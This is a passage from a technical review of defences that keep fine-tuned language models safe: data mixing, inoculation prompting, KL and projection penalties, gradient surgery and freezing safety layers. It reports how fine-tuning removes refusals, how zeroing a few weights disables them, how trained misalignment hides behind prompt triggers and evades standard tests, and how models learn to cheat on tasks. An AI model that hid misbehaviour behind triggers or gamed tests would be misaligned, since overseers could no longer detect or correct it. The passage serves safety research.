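|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 1% | 12.4% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 20.0% | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 33.4% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
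| 50% | 0.6% | 27.7% | 0.2% | 16.2% |

In these experiments, selecting which examples to add improved coherence more than alignment. In a 32-billion-parameter model, Interleaving++ left less misalignment than random selection on only two of the four datasets with 5% added data, but on all four with 20% or 50%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

### Using the starting model's own answers

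Answers from another source teach the model that source's style along with its good behavior. Kaczér and colleagues kept the WildGuardMix prompts but had the starting model write the answers. With 5% added to the bad legal advice, the larger model gave incoherent answers 1.7% of the time, compared with 7.6% with the original answers. With insecure code, the figures were 0.1% and 6.4%. Misalignment was about the same with both sets of answers.

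A model's own answers disturb it less because, on average, they give it nothing new to learn. If answers y come from the model's own distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. Over many answers sampled from the starting model, these effects cancel out, so the added examples have almost no average effect on the weights at the start of training. Once the task data has changed the weights, the starting model's answers are no longer typical of the adapted model, and training on them moves it back towards its starting behavior. Another model's answers affect the weights from the first step, moving the model towards their wording and length as well as towards good behavior.

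### Mixing can hide misalignment

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing in benign examples can leave misalignment that standard questions miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code diluted with helpful chat answers. On the standard questions, the models looked well aligned even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt told them to write their answers as Python strings, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time, with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. GPT-4.1 had written the chat answers, so training it on its own answers did not solve the problem.

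The effect was weaker with recipes. One in five of GPT-4o's fine-tuning examples was a poisonous fish recipe, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry.

A model trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples can fit all the data by behaving badly when a prompt involves code or fish and well elsewhere. Training GPT-4o on the insecure code first and on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards left much less hidden misalignment than mixing them, 0.41% under the coding prompt. Dubiński's group points out that Kaczér's method is also a form of mixing. It is still unclear whether choosing examples by loss gap avoids the problem.

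### Changing the prompt between training and use

If a model can tie bad behavior to code, it can also tie it to a prompt, which a defender can use. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proposed an early defense of this kind, called Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024). The developer leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and restores it when people use the model. If the prompt were present in training, the model could learn to answer eagerly despite it, so leaving it out plausibly protects the link between the prompt and refusal.

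In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, then removes it before the model is used. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. They wanted the model to learn to capitalise its answers but not to write them in Spanish, so they put "You always respond in Spanish" before every example.

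With that instruction, the model already assigns Spanish words a high probability, so they add little to the loss and do little to push its weights toward Spanish. Capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns to use them.

Tan's group then tested the model with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise." It answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, although no training answer had been in English. When they inoculated against capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary lower-case Spanish 96% of the time. But without "Be concise" in the test prompt, the share of capitalised English answers was only 35%.

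The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. GPT-4.1 then showed much less broad misalignment in all three cases, but it still wrote insecure code. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

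The wording of the prompt matters. On insecure code, Tan's group found that a prompt gave no protection when it closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code. They also trained a Qwen model to associate a character called Alice with speaking German. "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against German in that model, but not in one without the earlier training. This is good evidence that the prompt works by raising the probability the model assigns to the behavior. Preventative steering applies the same idea to activations.

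### Choosing an inoculation prompt

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one test, they fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model entirely on code that passed the visible test case by hard-coding the answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before this training. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid Python without learning to hard-code answers.

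All four prompts also beat Lyu's method in this test, as did most of the prompts for toxic Reddit replies. But Lyu's method was meant to preserve general safety training, and these experiments tested specific unwanted behaviors, so they don't show which method protects refusals better.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by trying several on the starting model and keeping the one that brings out the most unwanted behavior. The correlation between how much unwanted behavior a prompt brought out and how well it later protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the pretrained Qwen model never cheated when prompted to, so the measure couldn't rank the prompts. Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy in a maths task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much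 less effective.

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* raises a further doubt about that task, because a model can stop agreeing with a false claim without learning to give the right answer. When the paper rebuilt the task to prevent shortcuts, inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

The defender also has to know which behavior to ask for. That is feasible for insecure code, but when a customer's harmless data slightly weakens refusals, there may be no obvious trait to name. Inoculation can also make misuse easier. Two of the six models that Wichers's group tested became more likely to follow explicit requests for bad behavior.

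### When the unwanted behavior returns

Inoculation relies on the model tying the behavior to the training prompt, so restoring the prompt may bring the behavior back. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the apparent protection comes from testing the model under a different prompt. Even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make what the model learns, including skills the developer wants, depend on that prompt. The failed prompt in Tan's experiment shows that the prompt's content matters too, so both effects probably contribute.

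Dubiński and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of when the behavior returns. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as the 90 answers. They also trained ten copies with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one copy, but most of the others almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt.

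Those nine copies named Hitler nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some copies but made others name him in up to 90% of answers. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. With a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, the trained behavior returned only under very similar wording, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

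The leak can be smaller when the model trains on its own answers. Dubiński's group used inoculation while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if a Qwen model had written them. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

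Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the exact prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it but left the empty tags. An earlier run without any reasoning format gave 18.4%, so much of the improvement may come from the format or other differences between the runs.

These results may help explain a more favorable one from Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its production reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The attempts included reasoning, and Anthropic tested the model without the training prompt. The unwanted behavior was cheating on tasks, which Dubiński's group considers less inherently harmful than insecure code. Alex Mallen, who worked on the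 Wichers paper, notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's training, while supervised fine-tuning needed prompts describing the exact misbehavior.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that varying the wording of the inoculation prompt during training makes the model depend on it less. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) restores the prompt after training and teaches the model to answer as it would without the prompt. Using an invented word that users would never type did not prevent leaks in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Every system prompt containing the word raised misalignment, and English synonyms often did too.

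*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter. The method trains one LoRA on the unwanted trait, holds it fixed while a second LoRA learns the task, and then discards the first. This leaves no training prompt to act as a trigger. In three setups where inoculation prompting leaked, Riché, Tan and colleagues found no added leaks from the simplest version of the adapter. It also suppressed hate speech, which the safety-trained model had refused to produce when prompted. However, the model learned less of the wanted behavior than it did with inoculation prompting.

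## Can the weights be kept close to the safe starting model?

A provider can limit how much fine-tuning changes the weights without altering the customer's data. A penalty limits how far the weights move from the starting model, while a projection removes the part of each update that would reduce safety. In small open models, both methods have prevented much of the damage to safety. But penalties also limit changes that the customer wants, and it is doubtful that anyone can cleanly separate the unsafe part of an update from the useful part.

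### Penalising distance

The simplest penalty adds the squared size of the weight update to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Here θ₀ denotes the starting weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the second term is λ(θ − θ₀), so the penalty pulls each weight back toward its starting value in proportion to how far it has moved. A weight that has moved 0.02 gets twice the pull of one that has moved 0.01.

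Gentler training also keeps the weights close, without a penalty term. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% in Llama models, without making the models less useful. Unsafe answers were counted by keyword matching, which is cruder than using a judge model. The paper's own method also keeps a running average of the weights during training, which smooths out abrupt changes.

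Lisa, which Tiansheng Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines a distance penalty with safety examples. Training alternates between the customer's data and safety data, and in each phase the penalty keeps the weights near where the previous phase ended. Because this reference point moves, the weights can drift far from the starting model over many short phases, even if each phase changes them only slightly.

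This may be why Lisa works poorly on heavily contaminated data. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Compared with no defence, Lisa reduced the attack success rate from 34.9% to 13.1% when 5% of the data was harmful, but only from 53.8% to 44.5% when 25% was harmful.

LDIFS measures distance between activations instead of weights. It adds the squared distance between the adapted and starting models' residual streams to the loss. Kaczér and colleagues applied it at every fifth layer and found almost no effect on emergent misalignment. After training on bad legal advice, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time with LDIFS and 25.3% without it.

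### Penalising changes in the output

Distance is a poor guide to behavior, since a few gradient steps can undo a model's refusals. Many defenders therefore penalise changes in the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adapted and starting models:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z)\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

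The sum runs over every possible next token z, and the training program averages the result over positions in the text. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more.

Computing it requires the starting model's predictions on the same text. With LoRA, a second pass with the adapter switched off supplies them.

Suppose the starting model gives some token a probability of 0.05, the adapted model gives it 0.95, and each model gives the remainder to a single alternative. The divergence is

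$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The token might begin a correct diagnosis or a recipe for poison. The penalty is 2.65λ either way.

The penalty strength λ determines how far training can move the token's probability. If training could adjust this token alone, the task loss and the penalty would balance at a probability of about 0.999 with λ = 0.1 and about 0.40 with λ = 1.

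Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty against emergent misalignment, with λ = 0.1. After training on bad legal advice, the penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions from 25.3% to 2.2% and incoherent ones from 22.7% to 2.3%. It also cut misaligned answers to legal questions from 22.7% to 8.7%. Losing the bad legal advice does no harm, but it shows that the penalty suppressed the behavior being trained as well as its side effects. The penalty also stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators, a task very different from anything it had learned before.

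In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, on harmless mathematics and programming data. They took 112 measurements of traits such as refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy.

| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change from the starting model (percentage points) | 4.68 | 4.26 | 3.80 | 2.29 |
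| Measurements that clearly changed, out of 112 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 13 |

The strongest penalty removed about half of the drift, and the weakest did little. In a wider test of four models without the penalty, drift improved about as many scores as it worsened. The penalty reduced the improvements too, because it limits change whether or not the change is good.

Stopping early is unlikely to be a good substitute. Elcock and colleagues found that models had often drifted substantially by the time they learned the task. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks caused much less drift, with an average change of 1.53 points across the four models, compared with 4.96 for supervised fine-tuning. This is probably partly because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts. However, it needs tasks whose answers a program can check.

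A penalty protects a model only during training that includes it. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Anna Soligo and others that misalignment suppressed by a KL penalty returned after minimal further training without one. This would be expected if, as Soligo proposes, emergent misalignment occurs because the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. The penalty keeps the model from the general solution but doesn't make that solution harder to reach later. A provider would have to apply the penalty in every later round of training, and could not do so once someone else had the weights.

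### Choosing where the penalty applies

Trainers usually compute the KL penalty on the task data. If that data consists of maths problems, the penalty directly limits changes only in the answers to maths problems, and any protection it gives to refusals of harmful requests is a side effect.

Yi and colleagues instead compute the penalty on a small trusted set of harmful requests, while the model learns the task from the customer's data. They compared this with training on written refusals to the same requests. Using ten requests, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time with the KL penalty and 31.5% with the written refusals. A written refusal tells the model only which token should come next, while the starting model's output gives a target probability for every token in the vocabulary. (Both versions also used the gradient correction described below.)

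Another option is to focus on the first few tokens of the answer, which largely determine whether a model refuses. Qi and Panda's group proposed a tight constraint on how far the probabilities of those tokens can move, and a loose one on the rest of the answer. The model can then learn new content while still beginning its answers much as it did before. The constraint gets in the way when a customer wants to change how answers begin, for instance to train the model as a classifier that replies with a single label.

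*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the penalty only to a small set of safety-related tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. On every dataset tested, attacks succeeded less often than with a penalty on all tokens, probably because a full-vocabulary penalty mostly constrains words unrelated to refusing.

An adaptive penalty changes its strength, λ, from batch to batch. A judge model scores each batch for harm, or a small classifier estimates harmful intent from the activations. Training then keeps the model close to the starting model on risky batches and proceeds normally on the others, so the penalty interferes much less with fine-tuning when a customer's data is mostly good. But the protection depends on detecting the risk, and the list and arithmetic examples that weakened refusals in the tests by He and colleagues would probably look safe to a judge that reads only the text.

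### Keeping updates on a safe direction

A distance penalty treats all directions in weight space alike, although some are far more dangerous than others. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to get an alignment direction, d. They then moved the safety-trained model along d, and separately along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning update, until it became unsafe. Llama-2 could be moved 13 times as far along d as along the harmful direction, Qwen-2 44 times as far and Gemma-2 67 times as far.

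This suggests splitting each weight update into a part along d, which the defender keeps, and a remainder, which the defender removes or shrinks:

$$\Delta W = C\,\Delta W + (I - C)\,\Delta W, \qquad C = d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top$$

Safe LoRA (Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the weights after training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as comparing each LoRA update with the alignment direction and projecting it only if it deviates too far. Safe LoRA needs no data or further training, but it needs the pretrained model's weights, which some developers don't release.

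AsFT uses the same direction during training. It adds λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖² to the loss, which penalises movement off the alignment direction but still allows it when the task requires it. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, AsFT cut attack success on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 56.0% to 14.4% for school maths and from 17.6% to 4.0% for news classification. With Safe LoRA, the rates were 36.0% and 5.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA's abrupt projection disrupts features that depend on several layers, while a penalty during training lets the layers adjust to one another.

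Another version is designed for models whose pretrained weights are unavailable. It estimates harmful directions from harmful examples and keeps fine-tuning updates away from them. Averaged over five dataset sizes, the attack success rate was 14.8% without a defence, 9.0% with this version and 3.2% with the original.

It is unclear whether AsFT's penalty does much more than limit the overall size of the update. Yang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 between harmful updates and the alignment direction, and took this as evidence that harm lies off that direction. But random directions also had a similarity close to zero, about 0.0085. Treated as one long vector, a random update has less than 0.01% of its squared length along the alignment direction, so penalizing the rest is nearly the same as penalizing the whole update.

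If useful updates also lie mostly outside the alignment direction, AsFT may work largely as an ordinary distance penalty. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead left attack success high. This result doesn't show whether AsFT works through its choice of direction or by limiting distance, since a penalty along the alignment direction would barely restrict the update. Comparing AsFT with a plain distance penalty of matched strength would help settle the question.

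### Protecting the response to harmful inputs

SaLoRA and GuardSpace use the model's activations on harmful prompts to find the directions to protect, so neither needs the pretrained weights. Both act during training.

SaLoRA, which Mingjie Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, restricts what the adapter can add to a layer's output. A fixed module after the adapter removes any component along the features the starting model uses for safety. SaLoRA also initializes the adapter's weights to values suited to the task.

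GuardSpace restricts the adapter's input instead. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, run several hundred harmful prompts through the starting model and record the inputs to each layer. They then find the null space, meaning the directions in which none of these inputs has any component. A matrix P projects onto that space, and the adapted layer computes

$$(W' + BAP)\,x,$$

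where W′ is the frozen weights. For any recorded input x, Px is zero, so the adapter adds nothing, whatever values A and B take during training.

A two-dimensional example shows the extent of the protection. Suppose the protected input is (1, 0) and training would add (0.3, 0.5) to one row of the weight matrix. The projection sets the first number to zero, leaving an update of (0, 0.5).

| Input | Change in output without projection | Change with projection |
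|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), protected | 0.30 | 0 |
| (0, 1), from the task | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.8, 0.6), an unseen harmful request | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The protected input gives exactly the same output as before, and the output for the task input changes by the full intended amount. The unseen request resembles the protected input but also has a component outside that input's direction, and the update still acts on that component. Protecting the unseen request as well would leave no direction in which to learn the task.

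The same limit applies to real layers, although they have more dimensions. Each layer input in this Llama-2 model has at least 4,096 numbers, and the tokens of 520 prompts could easily supply more vectors than that, leaving no direction completely empty. An implementation would then have to treat nearly empty directions as empty, which makes the protection approximate. Even exact protection of a prompt would guarantee only the first token of the answer, because each later token adds new inputs. That may often be enough, since a model that starts by refusing usually continues to refuse.

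A few hundred harmful prompts were enough to build an effective projector. When Zhang and colleagues used 120, attack success after training on maths was 24.8%. With more than 220 prompts, it fell to between 4% and 6% and then levelled off.

GuardSpace also starts its adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts, and freezes the rest. This step contributes little to safety. Removing it raised attack success from 3.6% to 5.2%, while removing the projector raised attack success to 52.0%, almost as high as with ordinary LoRA (56.0%).

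Zhang's group compared several methods on Llama-2, using 1,000 maths examples and replacing up to a fifth of them with harmful ones. The starting model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests and solved 13.8% of the maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy and the attack success for each share of harmful data.

| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
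| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 24.5% |
| Lisa | 14.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% | 23.8% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 24.3% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 25.9% |

The figures are noisy. Attack success with ordinary LoRA fell by 22 points when the share of harmful data rose from 10% to 15%, so differences of a few points mean little. GuardSpace's lead on contaminated data is too large for noise to explain, although its developers ran the comparison themselves.

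The column for harmless data matters most to an ordinary customer. Safe LoRA had no effect on safety there, and Lisa left the model less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. AsFT and GuardSpace kept the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning.

SaLoRA is missing from the table because Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce its results and found that it consistently did worse than all the other defences in their set-up. Bach and colleagues got good results from SaLoRA on three models, but they fine-tuned on harmless data and took the prompts for building its safety module and for testing it from the same dataset. A projection that protects particular activations may depend heavily on how closely the test prompts resemble those used to build it.

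### Correcting the gradient at each step

The methods above choose their safe directions before training begins. SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, finds a new one at every step. It computes one gradient from a batch of the customer's data and another from a batch of safety data. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the task would damage safety, and the method removes the conflicting part:

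$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

The program then adds the safety gradient and takes the step. Suppose the customer's gradient is (3, −2) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Without the correction, their sum is (3, −1), and a step against it raises the safety loss because the −2 in the customer's gradient outweighs the 1 in the safety gradient. The correction changes the customer's gradient to (3, 0), so the sum becomes (3, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses. This procedure is called gradient surgery.

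The surgery removes less when the data is harmless. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between the two gradients of 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. On harmless data the gradients are almost perpendicular on average, so SafeGrad mostly amounts to training on safety data alongside the task. Earlier experiments showed that harmless data can still weaken refusals, so it isn't necessarily safe to train on even when the gradients don't conflict on average.

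The method worked well on contaminated data, and twenty safety examples were enough. With the small Gemma model, attack success stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 25%. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary training.

Gradient surgery accounts for only part of SafeGrad's improvement. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, mixing in 100 written refusals gave an attack success rate of 32.7%, compared with 11.7% for SafeGrad with written refusals and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL penalty. Some of the gain probably comes from training on more safety data, since SafeGrad uses a batch of it at every step, whereas refusals make up only about a tenth of the examples in a mixed dataset.

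### Repairing the model after training

A provider that has already trained a model can blend it with a safer one. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, in *SafeMERGE*, do this layer by layer. They use cosine similarity to test whether each layer's update has departed from safe behavior. Layers that pass keep their fine-tuned weights, while each layer that fails becomes a weighted average of its fine-tuned version and the same layer in a safety-aligned model:

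$$W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha W_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\alpha) W_{\text{safe}}$$

If the safe model is the starting model, the merged weights equal the starting weights plus αΔW, so merging shrinks the fine-tuning update in the suspect layers, by half if α is 0.5. If the safe model has had additional safety training, merging also adds some of the changes from that training. Djuhera and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models after training on school maths and on questions about medical research. Most layers may need no change, so the customer loses less of what fine-tuning added than with a repair to the whole network. But the similarity test has to pick out the right layers.

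Bach and colleagues instead search for a small further update that makes harmful answers less likely. They maximise the loss on a set of harmful examples while letting the loss on ordinary examples rise by at most about 0.1. They estimate the curvature of this second loss to find directions in which the weights can move with little effect on the task.

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Dolly raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 3.0%. However, the repair was partly superficial. When the researchers supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the repaired model continued with harmful content 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the starting model.

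### Are there safe directions to protect?

Safe LoRA and AsFT assume that the difference between pretrained and safety-trained weights relates specifically to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They broke the weight difference into directions, ranked by size. They fine-tuned the safety-trained models on maths, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two, and examined how the resulting updates related to the top-ranked directions.

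Harmful and useful updates had about the same share of their size in those directions. Keeping only that part of an update preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, whether the effect was better maths or more harmful answers. Any change in those directions seems to have a large effect on behavior.

Full training on the mixture, a fifth of which was harmful, raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and its average harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the top half of the directions gave an accuracy of 65% and a harmfulness score of 1.69, so the model kept a third of the improvement in maths and about two-fifths of the added harm. Removing the top directions instead was no better, since it reduced both usefulness and harm.

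Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the updates with one another. The harmful update overlapped most with the maths update. If safety had its own region of weight space, harmful training should instead have acted in the same region as safety training, but in reverse. The results for activations were similar, since those from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those from maths problems.

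Bach and colleagues instead infer that safety occupies a distinct region that fine-tuning leaves mostly undisturbed. Across harmful examples, the loss before fine-tuning correlated at 0.85 to 0.99 with the loss afterwards, while the correlations for other kinds of text varied widely. This evidence is weak, because the correlation can stay high even when every harmful answer becomes somewhat more likely. The Llama 3.1 model had a correlation of 0.995, yet after fine-tuning it complied with a quarter of harmful requests, up from almost none.

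The results from Ponkshe's group count most heavily against Safe LoRA, which removes part of an update after training, when the model can no longer compensate for the loss. With a constraint during training, the training process can search the remaining directions for another way to learn the task. GuardSpace also doesn't need safety to have its own region of weight space. It needs only enough room outside the inputs it protects to learn the task, and school maths, news topics and movie-review sentiment may not need much.

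Overlaps between large groups of directions also do not rule out a single narrow one, such as the compliance direction that DataShield uses to score examples. A defender might do better to protect a few such directions than to look for a safe region. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) constrains weights and activations together. But a customer who knows which directions the provider protects could still try to write data that damages safety through the others.

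## Does freezing the layers that carry safety protect it?

A defender can also freeze some of the model's layers, keeping their weights fixed during fine-tuning. If a few layers are mainly responsible for recognising harmful requests, freezing them might preserve refusals while the other layers learn the task. In some small open models, this works when the fine-tuning data contains a handful of harmful examples, but it fails with a hundred, even when more than half of the layers are frozen.

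### Locating the safety layers

A layer here is one of the stacked blocks that make up the network, each containing several weight matrices. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers. Shen Li, Liuyi Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where a safety-trained model begins to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. They searched four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in two stages.

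In the first stage they gave each model 100 harmful and 100 ordinary questions and recorded the vector at the last token after every layer. They then measured the angle between the vectors u and v of two questions:

$$\text{angle}(u, v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They did this for random pairs of ordinary questions and for pairs with one ordinary and one harmful question. Suppose that at some layer the ordinary pairs have an average cosine of 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and the mixed pairs have an average of 0.6, or about 53 degrees. The gap is then 16 degrees. In the real models, there was almost no gap in the first few layers. It widened in the middle layers and then levelled off, and the layers where it widened gave a rough first estimate.

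The second stage refines this estimate using over-refusal. The researchers multiplied all the weights in a candidate band of layers by a constant and counted how many of 731 harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refused. Then they extended the band by one layer and counted again. With a constant above 1, adding a layer that matters for safety should raise the count, while adding an irrelevant layer should dilute the effect and lower it. The band therefore ends where refusals peak. (With a constant below 1, it ends where they reach their minimum.)

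According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, this gave layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3, 6 to 14 in Llama 2, 6 to 11 in an 18-layer Gemma model and 11 to 15 in Phi-3. Microsoft had not released a pretrained version of Phi-3, but the pretrained versions of the other three models showed no such gap, which suggested that safety training creates these layers.

That inference now looks doubtful. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. Its AUC was 0.91 to 0.94 in three pretrained models and 0.95 to 0.98 in their safety-trained versions. Both findings can be right, because a classifier needs only one direction in which the prompts differ, while the angle depends on the whole vector. But if the pretrained model's activations already distinguish the prompts, the layers where the gap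 widens may not be where the model acquires its tendency to refuse.

### Blocking the gradient

Shen Li's group turned the finding into a training rule called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, or SPPFT. If S is the set of safety layers, each training step changes the weights of layer ℓ by

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta\, m_\ell\, g_\ell, \qquad m_\ell = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \in S \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

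where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. The weight update in the safety layers is exactly zero. Their output can still change, though, because the layers below them keep training. A frozen layer that used to receive h and compute Wh may now receive something else.

Shen Li's group reports that SPPFT preserved much more safety than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance and less computation. According to Baek, the tests used ordinary training data, openly harmful data, and data for two less direct attacks. One of these attacks was a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger.

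An earlier experiment on individual weights had been less encouraging. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. One of their methods scored each weight by how much the loss on a refusal would change if they set that weight to zero:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \left| W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

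A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, so removing it would change the loss by roughly 0.1. The researchers averaged these scores over many refusals.

Many high-scoring weights also matter for ordinary answers, since a model has to process a request's meaning to detect that it is harmful. Wei's group therefore scored the weights again on harmless instructions and selected the ones that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary help, about 3% of the total. Setting these weights to zero raised attack success from 0% to over 90% and did little damage to general ability.

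When Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights instead, the model stayed safe only when the fine-tuning was minor. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Their first result shows that the model needs these weights to refuse, but a defence by freezing also requires that the model refuse whenever the weights are intact, which that result doesn't show.

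### Do different prompts lead to the same region?

Perhaps freezing sometimes fails because the defender has frozen the wrong weights. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined this by checking whether four methods for finding a safety region each identify the same region when the harmful prompts change. The methods work on individual weights, rows and columns of weight matrices, LoRA weights and whole layers.

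For each of the first three, they used ten sets of harmful prompts to find ten regions, then measured the overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}$$

The numerator counts the parts that appear in all ten regions, and the denominator counts those in at least one. A value of 1 means every dataset gave the same region. The approach for individual weights has two scoring rules, SNIP (the formula above) and Wanda, which scores a weight by its effect on the layer's output.

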